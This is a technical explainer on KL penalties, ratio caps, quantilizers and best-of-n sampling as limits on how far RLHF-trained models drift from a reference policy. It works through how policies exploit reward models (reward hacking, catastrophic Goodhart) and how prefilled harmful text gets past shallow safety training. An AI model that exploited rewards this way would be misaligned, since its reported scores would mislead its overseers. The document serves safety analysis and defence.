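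Something similar happened in Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation experiments. Before training, the model began its summary by copying the first three words of the source in 1.3% of cases on Reddit posts and 10.4% on news articles. Afterwards it did so in 28.3% and 77.6%. The penalty was in force throughout, with β = 0.03 for the posts and 0.1 for the articles. In both cases the odds of copying rose about thirtyfold. At β = 0.03, a reward advantage of 0.03 × ln 30, or about 0.1, is enough to do that at the optimum, and Ziegler and colleagues had scaled the reward so that its standard deviation was 1. (Copying was not all bad. By the researchers' own check, 26 of 30 summaries of posts were accurate after training, against 6 of 30 before. But they suspected that people were preferring copied text partly because it was quick to check.)

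A response that the reference model gives exactly zero probability stays at zero, because multiplying zero by e^(r/β) leaves zero. This guarantee rarely applies, because language models normally give every token some probability, however small. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best policy then gives every option some probability too. Truncated sampling, which drops the least likely tokens before choosing one, does produce zeros. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), an open language model, was trained with truncated sampling so that the algorithm never learned from extremely unlikely tokens.

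Training also cannot reinforce a response until the model produces it. Clay and colleagues rewarded models only for producing one exact film quotation. A model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time learned to do so reliably after some 40 steps without progress, but one that started at about 0.5% never did. When similar text earned partial credit, training could succeed even from a negligible starting probability. An exploit that a model produces 0.1% of the time might therefore go undiscovered under a pass-or-fail reward, but a reward model's graded scores can lead training towards it step by step.

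### The same penalty on a robot's actions

The steering example in the first section used a squared distance as the KL divergence between two bell curves of equal width. To see why, let the learned policy and the anchor have the same standard deviation σ and the average actions m and m_ref. For any action x, the log of the density ratio is

[(x − m_ref)² − (x − m)²] / (2σ²)

The average of (x − m)² over the learned policy's actions is σ², and the average of (x − m_ref)² is σ² + (m − m_ref)². The σ² terms cancel, so the KL divergence is (m − m_ref)²/(2σ²). The same squared distance connects blending to a penalty in Cheng and colleagues' lemma.

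The formula for π* gives the same answer as the steering example, where the reward rose by 10 per unit of steering and σ was 0.1. Multiplying a bell curve by e^(10x/β) moves its centre by 10σ²/β = 0.1/β and leaves its width unchanged.

Since σ² is in the denominator, the same deviation incurs a much larger penalty when the anchor has a smaller spread σ. Moving the average action by 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.5 nats at σ = 0.1 and 50 nats at σ = 0.01. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) tested this with an anchor whose average actions achieved 60% of the best possible performance. As the researchers shrank its spread towards zero, the penalty and the gradients grew extremely large, and training became unstable or stopped improving. An anchor with good average actions can therefore still prevent learning if its spread is too small.

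Unlike a cap or a bounded blend, the penalty sets no fixed limit on how far the model can diverge from its base. With β = 2, the exploit in the three-response example has a probability of 1.1%. If its reward were 10 instead of 5, the probability would be 12%, and at a reward of 20 it would be 95%. Scaling the reward to a standard deviation of 1, as Ziegler and colleagues did, gives β a consistent meaning for typical responses, but an exploit is atypical by definition, and scaling does not limit its score.

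### Estimating the penalty from samples

Nobody can calculate the exact KL divergence between two language models over whole responses, because there are too many possible responses. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10^113 possible continuations of 24 tokens. Developers instead estimate the divergence from the responses the model produces during training.

The density ratio of a sampled response x is w = π(x)/π_ref(x). *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) compares three common estimators of KL divergence. The table applies them to the first section's example, where the learned policy brakes with probability 0.6 and swerves with probability 0.4, while the anchor brakes with probability 0.9 and swerves with probability 0.1. The true KL divergence is 0.31.

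| Estimator | Formula | If it brakes | If it swerves | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | ln w | −0.41 | 1.39 | 0.31 |
| k2 | ½(ln w)² | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| k3 | 1/w − 1 + ln w | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.31 |

Both k1 and k3 are right on average, and many developers have adopted k3 because its values also vary less and are never negative. But training changes the policy using the penalty's gradient, not its value, and an estimator with the right average value can have the wrong gradient.

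The gradient also depends on where the developer puts the estimate. The developer can subtract it from the reward as a plain number, in which case the algorithm makes heavily penalised responses less likely, as it does with responses that score badly. PPO, the algorithm Ziegler and colleagues used, typically does this with k1. Alternatively, the developer can add the estimate to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, and let the software differentiate it directly. GRPO, a widely used algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt, does this with k3.

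In the braking example, the true KL divergence rises by 0.43 for each unit increase in the log-odds of swerving. These are the values that each method gives on average:

| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.43 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| k3 | 0.13 | 0.30 |

Only k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss are correct, as Liu and colleagues prove in general for responses treated as single actions. The others fail because changing the policy affects the average penalty both by changing how often each response occurs and by changing the estimate for each response. An estimate in the reward captures only the first effect, and one in the loss captures only the second. For k1, the second effect averages to zero, so putting the estimate in the reward is enough. For k3, both effects matter, and their sum, 0.13 + 0.30, gives the correct 0.43.

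Putting k1 in the loss adds noise without pulling the model towards the reference model. Liu and colleagues trained a small mathematics model this way with β = 0.5 and got almost the same result as with no penalty. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained two larger models on mathematics problems and found that the noise made some runs unstable.

Using k3 in the reward is worse. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, it caused partial or complete collapse at all four values of β they tried, from 0.05 to 1. They suggest that the gradient's large bias and variance are the cause. To see how bad the bias can be, suppose the reference model brakes and swerves equally often, but the learned policy swerves only 1% of the time. The penalty should make swerving more common. But k3 is 45 for swerving and 0.19 for braking, so the algorithm penalises swerving far more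 and makes it even rarer. That raises k3 for swerving further, and the policy keeps moving away from the reference model.

### What k3 in the loss really penalises

GRPO's version of the penalty trains stably, but Shah and colleagues show that its gradient for each token is that of the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which is weighted by the reference model's probabilities. If the trained model makes a response w times as likely as the reference model does, the pull back towards the reference model should be ln w, but it is 1 − 1/w. At w = 900 that is 1.0 instead of 6.8, and it can never exceed 1.

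Reversing the penalty matters a great deal for rare exploits. If the three responses in the earlier example are single tokens, the policy that maximises reward under the reversed penalty gives each one the probability β·π_ref(x)/(μ − r(x)), where μ makes the probabilities sum to 1.

| β | Exploit with the intended penalty | Exploit with k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 59% |
| 1 | 11% | 80% |
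| 0.5 | 93% | 90% |

The reversed penalty mainly penalises a model for giving up responses that the reference model often produces. It penalises the model very little for adopting a response that the reference model almost never produces, and exploits are usually responses of this kind. A developer who chose β = 2 from the formula for π* and then used k3 in the loss could get a very different model from the one intended.

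Shah and colleagues compared k3 in the loss with k1 in the reward. At β = 0.05, Qwen2.5-7B scored 6% higher on average on mathematics and 19% higher on science questions outside the training subject with k1 in the reward. The gains for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were 16% and 4%. These are relative improvements from three training runs. Part of the difference may come from the strength of the penalty, since the same β has a different effect in the two versions and larger values lowered the scores in both. The experiments also provide little evidence about exploits, because the reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct, so no response could score five times as much as a good one.

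Most software estimates the penalty token by token and adds up the results, which makes the correct methods behave differently. When k1 is in the reward, an early token can be penalised for divergence later in the response, so the model can learn to avoid openings that lead to such divergence. When each token's k2 is in the loss, the penalty adjusts that token's probability but does not discourage the opening that led to it. Liu and colleagues' equivalence between the two methods holds when the log-ratio is summed over the whole response and then squared.

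### When the samples are out of date

To save time, developers often generate a large batch of responses and then update the model several times on it. After the first update, the responses come from a slightly older policy, so averaging over them no longer gives the average under the current policy. The usual correction multiplies each term by the current policy's probability divided by the old one's. PPO applies this ratio to the reward, and so also to a penalty inside the reward, but Liu and colleagues note that implementations that put the penalty in the loss commonly omit the ratio.

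*DeepSeek-V3.2* corrects the gradient of the k3 penalty by multiplying k3 by a ratio for each token: its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. According to the report, the uncorrected penalty can make training unstable when a sampled token has become much less likely under the current model than under the reference model. If the token is 100 times less likely, the uncorrected gradient pushes its probability back up with a weight of 99, whereas the correct weight is ln 100, or about 4.6.

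The correction helps even when the samples are fresh. The ratio is then 1, so the value of the estimate does not change, but the software also differentiates the ratio, which adds the missing first effect to the gradient. In the braking example, this adds 0.13 to the 0.30. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) proves that the corrected estimator has the right value and gradient. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes another fix for fresh samples, which reports the value of k3 but uses the gradient of k2.

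These proofs concern the divergence at each token, given the text before it. Correcting for whole responses would require multiplying the ratios of all their tokens, so small differences compound. If every token in a 1,000-token response is 1% more likely than before, the combined ratio is about 21,000, and a single response can dominate the update. Shah and colleagues therefore relied on experiments for this case. When the samples came from a policy many updates old, training was unstable without a penalty but stable with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, even though neither gradient was exact.

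### Adjusting β to reach a target

Even with a correct gradient, a given β does not produce a predictable amount of divergence. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let a simple controller adjust β during training:

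error = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

If the target is 10 nats and the divergence is 11, the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. At 15 nats the error would be 0.5, but the limit reduces it to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. When the divergence is below the target, β falls and the model can move further from the base model. Ziegler and colleagues used targets of 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 for vivid description.

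The controller makes the penalty act more like a limit on divergence. With a fixed β, a higher reward for the exploit leads to more divergence. With a target, the controller raises β until the divergence comes back down. In the three-response example, holding the divergence at 0.03 nats would keep the exploit's probability below 2% whatever its reward. However, the target applies only to the average over many prompts, so small divergences on most prompts can offset a large divergence on a few.

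The controller is also slow by design. Since β can rise by at most 2% per update, doubling it takes at least 35 updates. If the model suddenly found the exploit at β = 0.5, returning to β = 2 would take at least 70 updates, and the model would be learning from the exploit's reward throughout.

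## Calculating what a divergence limit permits

A controller like the one Ziegler and colleagues used can hold a model near a target of 10 nats, but that figure doesn't tell anyone how often the model might now do something harmful. Converting it into a probability takes four steps:

1. Name the bad event precisely enough that a person or program can read a complete response and decide whether it occurred.
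2. Estimate p, the event's probability under the anchor, with the prompts and settings that the model will meet in use.
3. Work out the KL divergence from the anchor over complete responses.
4. Calculate the highest probability h that the event could now have, given p and the divergence.

For step 4, sort all possible responses into two groups, those that contain the event and those that do not. The anchor's responses fall into the first group with probability p, and the trained model's with probability h. The divergence between the two policies is at least the divergence between these two-way splits:

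KL ≥ h·ln(h/p) + (1 − h)·ln((1 − h)/(1 − p))

*ThinkSafe* (2026) shows that the full KL divergence equals the right-hand side plus two terms that measure how the policies differ within each group. Neither term can be negative, so the right-hand side is never larger than the full divergence.

Suppose the anchor produces the event once in a million responses and the trained model produces it 1% of the time. The right-hand side is then 0.01 × ln 10,000 + 0.99 × ln 0.99, or about 0.08 nats. A model that has moved less than 0.08 nats therefore can't produce the event that often. Solving the formula for h gives the highest probability that each budget permits:

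| KL divergence of complete responses | p = 1 in 1,000 | p = 1 in a million | p = 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 0.82% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| 0.1 nats | 3.7% | 1.2% | 0.68% |
| 1 nat | 22% | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 10 nats | 100% | 76% | 52% |

As with the exploit in the previous section, rarity under the anchor helps little. A limit of 1 nat lets the learned policy raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 9.5%, and that of a one-in-a-billion event to 5.9%. To guarantee that a one-in-a-million event stays below ten in a million, a developer would have to keep the divergence under 0.000014 nats.

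These are the tightest limits that can be calculated from p and the KL divergence alone. A policy reaches the limit exactly if it multiplies the probability of every response in the first group by one factor and every response in the second group by another. The optimal policy under KL-penalised training has this form when the reward depends only on whether the event occurs. With other rewards, the result can still be close to the limit. In the previous section's three-response example, the exploit's probability rose from 0.1% under the reference model to 11.3% at β = 1, where the divergence was 0.49 nats. The formula's limit for that divergence is 12.6%.

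Many papers use a simpler bound, Pinsker's inequality, which limits total variation to √(KL/2). *ThinkSafe* derives it from the two-outcome formula. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) uses a looser version, in which a fine-tuned model's rate of harmful responses is at most the reference model's rate plus √(2·KL). Both bounds add the same amount whatever p is, so they work poorly for rare events. For a one-in-a-million event at 0.1 nats, the two-outcome formula permits a probability of 1.2%, while Pinsker's inequality permits 22% and the looser version permits 45%.

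The direction of the divergence also matters. GRPO's usual penalty follows the gradient of the reversed divergence. If a developer limits that divergence to K, a very rare event can reach a probability of about 1 − e^(−K), however small p is. This is 9.5% when K is 0.1 nats and 63% when K is 1 nat.

### Adding up the budget over tokens and prompts

A low average divergence per token in a training log can be misleading, because step 3 requires the divergence of complete responses. Log-ratios add up over tokens, so an average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, which permits a one-in-a-million event up to 76% of the time. At 100 tokens, the limit would be 9.5%. At 10,000 tokens, the total is 100 nats, which gives no protection because 13.8 nats is already enough to make the event certain.

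The same calculation applies to an agent that runs programs or browses the web. The environment's response to a given action has the same probability whichever policy chose the action, so these probabilities cancel in the ratio and only the model's own tokens contribute to the divergence. But if the bad event can happen at any point in a long task, the budget has to cover every token the model writes during it.

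Averaging over prompts is less of a problem. If p and the divergence are both averages over the same prompts, the table limits the average probability of the event, though not its probability on any one prompt. With an average of 0.1 nats, one prompt in a hundred could diverge by 10 nats while the others don't diverge at all, and on that prompt the event could occur 76% of the time.

### Capping the density ratio

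A limit on the density ratio gives a much stronger guarantee. Suppose no response is more than M times as likely under the learned policy as under the anchor. The event's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the responses that contain it, so it can't exceed M·p. With M = 16, a one-in-a-million event can become at most a 16-in-a-million event. If costs are never negative, the cap also limits expected cost, as in the first section's collision example. Nobody needs to list the costly responses in advance.

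A cap of M also keeps the KL divergence at or below ln M, because an average of log-ratios can't exceed the largest one. But a limit on KL divergence doesn't impose a similar cap on the ratios. A policy can stay within 0.1 nats and still make a one-in-a-million event 12,000 times more likely.

The cap has to apply to complete responses, because a cap of 2 on each token permits a ratio of more than a million after 20 tokens.

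*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a ratio threshold to combine a safe policy with an untested optimised one. The method caps each response's probability at the threshold times its probability under the safe policy, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The rescaling can raise the true cap far above the threshold. In the three-response example at β = 0.5, the optimised policy produces the exploit 93.1% of the time. A threshold of 10 cuts this to 1%, but the three probabilities then add up to only 0.079, so rescaling raises the exploit to 12.7%, or 127 times its probability under the safe policy. A true cap of 10 requires a threshold of about 0.7.

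Prinster and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing the threshold from its estimated effect on harm. They collect responses from the safe policy, record which ones violated a constraint, and weight each record by how much more likely the response would be under the combined policy. Starting from the safest threshold, they raise it until the estimate exceeds the user's tolerance for violations, then deploy the last threshold that passed. The estimate also allows for one more response that violates the constraint as badly as possible.

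With exact weights, the expected violation rate is at most the tolerance plus a term that grows with how much replacing one record would change the chosen threshold. In practice, the weights are approximate. In an experiment on optimising sequences that mimic biological molecules, more than 80% of the uncontrolled policy's proposals eventually violated the constraint, while the controlled policies kept to their chosen rates. Tolerances above 0.6 slightly improved the final results, probably because the policy wasted fewer trials on unusable sequences.

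The guarantee suits common violations better than rare ones. Even if the policy doesn't change, the allowance for the extra response adds about 1/(n + 1) to the estimate from n records. Certifying a rate of one in a million would therefore take about a million records. The guarantee also holds only on average across situations and possible sets of records, and it assumes that the mix of situations stays the same.

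### Quantilizers

For a fixed cap on the density ratio, the policy with the highest average score starts with the best-scoring actions and raises each one's probability as far as the cap allows, until the probabilities add up to 1. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls such a policy a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantilizer as ranking the anchor's actions by expected utility, keeping the top fraction q, and choosing among them at random in proportion to the anchor's probabilities.

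A q-quantilizer samples from the top fraction q of the anchor's actions. Each of those actions is 1/q times as likely as it was under the anchor, so expected cost rises by at most a factor of 1/q. A 0.1-quantilizer, which samples from the top 10%, has at most 10 times the anchor's expected cost, and a 0.01-quantilizer has at most 100 times.

In the three-response example, the exploit and the good response together make up exactly the top 10% of the reference model's responses. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore gives the good response 99% of the time and the exploit 1%. Its KL divergence is ln 10, or 2.3 nats. A KL-penalised policy with the same divergence (β ≈ 0.73) gives the good response 17.5% of the time and the exploit 41.8%. The example favours the quantilizer because q = 0.1 includes all of the good response and nothing ranked below it. At q = 0.001, the quantilizer would produce only the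 exploit.

A quantilizer depends on the anchor doing little harm when imitated. *When to use quantilization* gives the intuition for when this works: people may leave some possible failures out of a reward, but they should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly when the anchor's ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low utility. For example, if the anchor causes an accident in one run out of five, a limit that lets the accident rate rise by a factor of 10 permits an accident in every run.

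MIRI also notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Part of the difficulty is that the probability ratios multiply. At q = 0.1, each decision can make an action up to 10 times more likely than under the anchor, so six decisions can make a sequence of actions up to 10⁶ times more likely. If a disaster requires one particular combination of six actions that the anchor would choose once in a million runs, the quantilizer could choose it every time. Ranking complete plans and quantilizing once would keep the factor at 10, but the number of possible plans is usually enormous.

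### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling is a practical method similar to quantilization. It draws n responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest score. If a bad event has probability p under the reference model, the returned response contains it with probability at most n·p, because at least one of the n draws must contain it. Best-of-16 therefore produces a one-in-a-million event with probability at most 16 in a million, even if the scorer rates that event very highly.

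For years, papers gave the KL divergence of best-of-n as exactly ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.84 nats for n = 16. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that this is only an upper limit. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. The divergence of best-of-n from this model can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when every response is so unlikely that the n draws almost never include a repeat.

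A divergence of 1.84 nats would, by itself, allow a one-in-a-million event to happen 16.5% of the time, which is about 10,000 times the true limit for best-of-16. Two models with the same KL divergence can therefore carry very different risks, depending on whether a few responses have become vastly more likely or many have become moderately more likely.

The protection weakens as n grows. With a million draws, the chance that at least one contains the event is 63%, and if one does, a scorer that ranks the event highest will select it. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) reports a milder version of this on school mathematics problems, where accuracy first rose with the number of candidates and then fell, while the reward model's score kept rising.

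One remedy is to choose among the candidates at random, favoring those with higher scores. If a candidate with the highest possible score is only 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as one with the lowest, the ratio cap for 16 candidates falls from 16 to about 2.5. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) tested this soft selection with a strong and a weak reward model. With the weak one, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n, and soft selection reduced the decline.

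### Chi-squared divergence and a comparison

Chi-squared divergence lies between KL divergence and a ratio cap. It is the average density ratio under the learned policy, minus 1. Because it averages the ratio itself and not the logarithm, a few huge ratios raise it much more than they raise the KL divergence. Applying the two-group argument to it gives

h ≤ p + √(p(1 − p)·χ²)

The limit now shrinks with the square root of p, so a million times rarer means a thousand times lower.

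The table applies each measure to best-of-16. The third column gives the most that best-of-16 can differ from its reference model, and the last column gives what someone could conclude from that figure alone about a one-in-a-million event.

| Measure of drift | Highest probability of the event | Best-of-16 is at most | Limit for p = 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation, TV | p + TV | 0.78 | 78% |
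| KL divergence | Solve the two-outcome formula | 1.84 nats | 16.5% |
| Chi-squared, χ² | p + √(p(1 − p)·χ²) | 7.3 | 0.27% |
| Density ratio, M (n for best-of-n, 1/q for a quantilizer) | M·p | 16 | 0.0016% |

Bounding chi-squared divergence also limits how far a faulty reward model can mislead training. Huang and colleagues measure the reward model's mean squared error on the reference model's responses. Its average error on a new policy's responses is then at most √((1 + χ²) × mean squared error). If the root-mean-square error is 0.1 and χ² is 15, the reward model overrates the new policy's responses by at most 0.4 on average. Huang and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method of selecting responses can avoid a loss of this order.

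In the three-response example, the quantilizer and the KL-penalised policy both have a KL divergence of 2.3 nats, but their chi-squared divergences are 9 and 174, respectively. If the exploit's true value is 0, the reward model overrates the quantilizer's responses by 0.05 on average and the penalised policy's by 2.1.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses a measure that tolerates a few violations of a cap M on the ratio of the learned policy's probability to the anchor's. This measure, the E_M divergence, is the learned policy's total probability for responses whose ratio exceeds M, minus M times the anchor's probability for the same responses. If an event has probability p under the anchor, its probability under the learned policy is at most M·p + E_M. With M = 16 and E_M = 0.001, the limit for an event that is one in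 a million under the anchor is about 0.1%, nearly all of it from the E_M term.

They judge policies by how often their responses beat the reference model's in pairwise comparisons. By this standard, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal, and Huang and colleagues' method, which penalises chi-squared divergence when selecting a response, can do arbitrarily worse than a method based on E_M. The best measure therefore depends on what counts as success. For limiting rare harms, the ratio cap remains the strongest of those in the table. (Some developers also penalise chi-squared divergence during training.)

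### When the reward has a heavy tail

So far the question has been how often an event can happen. If scores have no upper limit, a policy can also gain by making a rare event more extreme. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that a KL penalty may fail completely in this case. They write the proxy reward as true quality plus an error, and ask how quickly high scores become rare under the anchor. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than every decaying exponential function of t as t grows. Incomes and stock-market returns are examples.

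Their construction picks a high threshold t and raises the total probability of responses that score above t, without changing the relative probabilities of those responses. Suppose the anchor's score exceeds t with probability 1/t³, so its average score is 1.5. The table shows the results of the construction at three thresholds.

| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding t, anchor | Chance of exceeding t, new policy | KL divergence (nats) | Rise in average score |
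|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | 15 |
| 1 million | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.01% | 0.003 | 150 |
| 1 billion | 10⁻²⁷ | 0.0001% | 0.00005 | 1,500 |

The average score rises without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero. Making a rare response more likely increases the divergence only in proportion to the logarithm of its rarity, and when the score has a heavy tail, that logarithm grows much more slowly than the score. In the last row, the new policy behaves like the anchor in all but one response in a million. Its average true quality is therefore almost the same as the anchor's, provided that true quality has a light tail. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

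With a light tail, the construction requires a large divergence. If the anchor's score exceeded t with probability e^(−t), the first row would require about 10 nats and the second about 100. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) uses inequalities to derive an upper bound on any change in average reward from the tail of the anchor's reward distribution. If that distribution is normal with standard deviation σ, the bound is σ·√(2·KL). The previous section showed that the optimal policy achieves this gain, and no other policy with the same divergence can exceed it.

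Kwa and colleagues also prove that the penalty can work. If the error is independent of true quality, both have light tails, and true quality has no upper limit, then lowering β raises the optimal policy's true quality without limit. The formula for π* makes this plausible. It multiplies each response's probability by e^(quality/β) × e^(error/β), and since the two are independent, the first factor favours better responses whatever the second does. For example, if quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the error has one of 2, both bell-shaped, then quality rises by 1/β and the error by 4/β. Only a fifth of the apparent improvement is real, but it keeps growing. (The tails have to be thinner than any exponential. With an exponential tail, the average score becomes infinite before β reaches zero.)

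Independence is a strong assumption. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true quality follows a standard bell curve, and the reward model makes errors only on responses with quality between −1 and 1. The errors average zero and have light tails. Yet the highest scores come almost entirely from these mediocre responses with large errors, because excellent responses are rarer still. However strictly one selects for score, average quality stays near 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the selection favours the top of the range. The objection to the independence assumption stands either way.)

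### What tests of reward models found

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat, and both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling's scores for the Llama responses roughly followed a bell curve, as did the Pythia-based model's scores for random text. Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous.

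Sampling can't reveal much about responses rarer than one in 16,000, so they also searched directly for token sequences with high scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's responses, but its probability under Llama was around e^(−1340). A policy that produced it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02, whereas heavy-tailed scores would allow a large gain for a small divergence.

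These results make catastrophic Goodhart unlikely for the two models tested, but they do not rule it out. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and the tests measured the tail of the whole score, not of the error. The theorem shows only that bad policies exist, and training would still have to find them. Ordinary sampling would almost never produce a response with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ unless graded scores guided training towards it.

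A fixed KL target limits how often an exploit occurs, but Kwa and colleagues point out that a policy at its target can still raise its score by making each exploit more extreme, and may give up quality elsewhere to do so. Clipping the reward to a fixed range prevents this, but the policy then doesn't respond to real differences beyond the range. A trading system with clipped rewards, for example, would treat a large loss and a ruinous one the same.

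### Estimating p and using the result

All the bounds on rare events need a value for p, which is hard to measure. If n independent responses from the anchor contain no bad event, the 95% upper limit on p is about 3/n. Showing that p is below one in a million therefore takes about three million clean responses, and ten thousand show only that p is below 0.03%. At p = 0.03%, a ratio cap of 16 permits a bad-event probability of 0.48%, compared with 0.0016% at one in a million. A KL budget of 0.1 nats permits 2.8% instead of 1.2%. The KL bound rises less because it depends only weakly on p, which also makes it loose for very rare events.

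The count also depends on how accurately the responses are labeled. An automated judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand can't by itself measure the rate of a one-in-a-million event, so people have to check the responses it flags. If the judge misses half of the real cases, the true p is twice the estimate.

The value of p also depends on the model's settings. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the language model Qwen3 with its reasoning mode off and on. In the 1.7-billion-parameter version, switching reasoning on raised the share of unsafe answers from 31.7% to 40.8%, although the weights were identical. An estimate of p from one mode would therefore be wrong for the other.

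The divergence also depends on the conditions in which it is measured. Latif and colleagues gave their model a safety prompt during training and removed it for testing, because users of an open model may not include one. A developer who measured a small KL divergence with such a prompt in place could not conclude anything about how the model behaves without the prompt. Both p and the divergence have to be measured under the conditions of use, including the prompts that attackers would choose.

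Even with good inputs, the calculation gives only a worst case. Suppose training teaches a model to begin every response with a greeting that the anchor used 10% of the time, and changes nothing else. The divergence is ln 10, or 2.3 nats, which would permit an event with a one-in-a-million probability under the anchor to happen 20% of the time. If the greeting is unrelated to the event, the true probability is still one in a million. A high bound is therefore a reason to test the trained model for the event directly.

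## Choosing the reference policy and checking what it can vouch for

Limiting a policy's drift from its anchor only protects against things the anchor itself rarely does, so the value of the limit depends on the choice of anchor. Designers mostly choose among four kinds of anchor, and the reasons for trusting them differ.

| Reference | What it learned from | Why people trust it | Where the evidence runs out |
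|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | Text from the web and books | It writes varied, fluent text | Harmful requests, which it often answers |
| Supervised fine-tuned model | Example answers that people wrote or checked | People vetted the examples | Situations the examples leave out |
| Safety-trained model | Examples and feedback that favour refusing harmful requests | It passes refusal tests | Replies that have already begun badly |
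| Model of human behaviour | Records of people acting, such as driving logs | People usually do the task safely | Situations that its own mistakes create |

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested two pretrained models and their safety-trained versions on 330 harmful requests. The pretrained Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them, and the safety-trained version to none. For Gemma-7B, the figures were 85.4% and 2.1%. A penalty for diverging from the pretrained Llama would therefore pull a model towards giving harmful answers to about two thirds of these requests.

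The safety-trained model's good record applies only to replies that it starts itself. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama completed it in 42.1% of cases, and when given 40 tokens, in 57.0%. Its safety training had mostly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens. If such a reference starts a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries, a policy can start one every time with a KL divergence from the reference of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, and after that the reference itself often continues the harmful answer.

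*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) describes the supervised fine-tuned model as the standard reference in preference training. That model probably has the same gap because, as Qi and colleagues point out, people don't naturally write examples that begin with harmful instructions and then turn into a refusal.

A designer can also anchor a policy to several models at once, and *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) analyses this approach. If the penalty is the average of two KL divergences, adding a weaker reference can reduce the protection from a stronger one. Suppose an exploit has probability 1% under a pretrained model and one in a million under a safety-trained one. The penalty for the exploit is 4.6 nats under the first and 13.8 under the second, which average to 9.2.

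### Why an imitator leaves room for acts nobody would take

Most references are imitations of something people trust more, such as careful human writers. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that the imitation can be a much weaker anchor than the original:

1. In an unfamiliar situation, an imitator can't know what the person would do, so it has to give some probability to acts that the person would never take.
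2. A reward-seeking policy can make those acts much more likely while staying close to the imitator.
3. Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward are often simple, in the sense that a short program can describe them.
4. A careful imitator gives simple behaviour more probability than complicated behaviour, so simple exploits cost the least.

Good imitation doesn't prevent this. Suppose a driver never runs red lights and an imitator runs 1% of them. The driver's KL divergence from the imitator is only 0.01 nats, but a learned policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator and infinite divergence from the driver.

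The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator, which considers every computable explanation of its data and gives an explanation that takes n bits to write down a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ. Call this imitator ξ. Let U be the agent's utility function, E an event that has just happened for the first time, and v any score below the best that the agent could expect. Then there is a policy π whose expected score exceeds v and for which

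KL(π‖ξ) < [d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(history))] / ln 2

K(·) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes its argument, ξ(history) is the probability the imitator assigned to the history so far, and d is a constant for the code that searches for a good policy.

The proof pairs every explanation of the person's behaviour with a twin that makes the same predictions until E happens and follows the high-scoring policy afterwards. The twin is longer by some number of bits, Δ, so it starts with at least 2^−Δ of the original's weight. Since E has never happened before, no past data can distinguish the two. The imitator must therefore keep at least 2^−Δ of its belief on the high-scoring policy, and switching to that policy costs at most Δ·ln 2 nats. (The published formula divides by ln 2 instead of multiplying, which makes the bound about twice as loose as the proof allows.)

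The bound doesn't depend on how safe the person was. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that could serve as E, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens more slowly than any computable function that grows to infinity. They also show that limiting total variation would be worse because, even with a perfect anchor, only reward-maximising actions would then become more likely.

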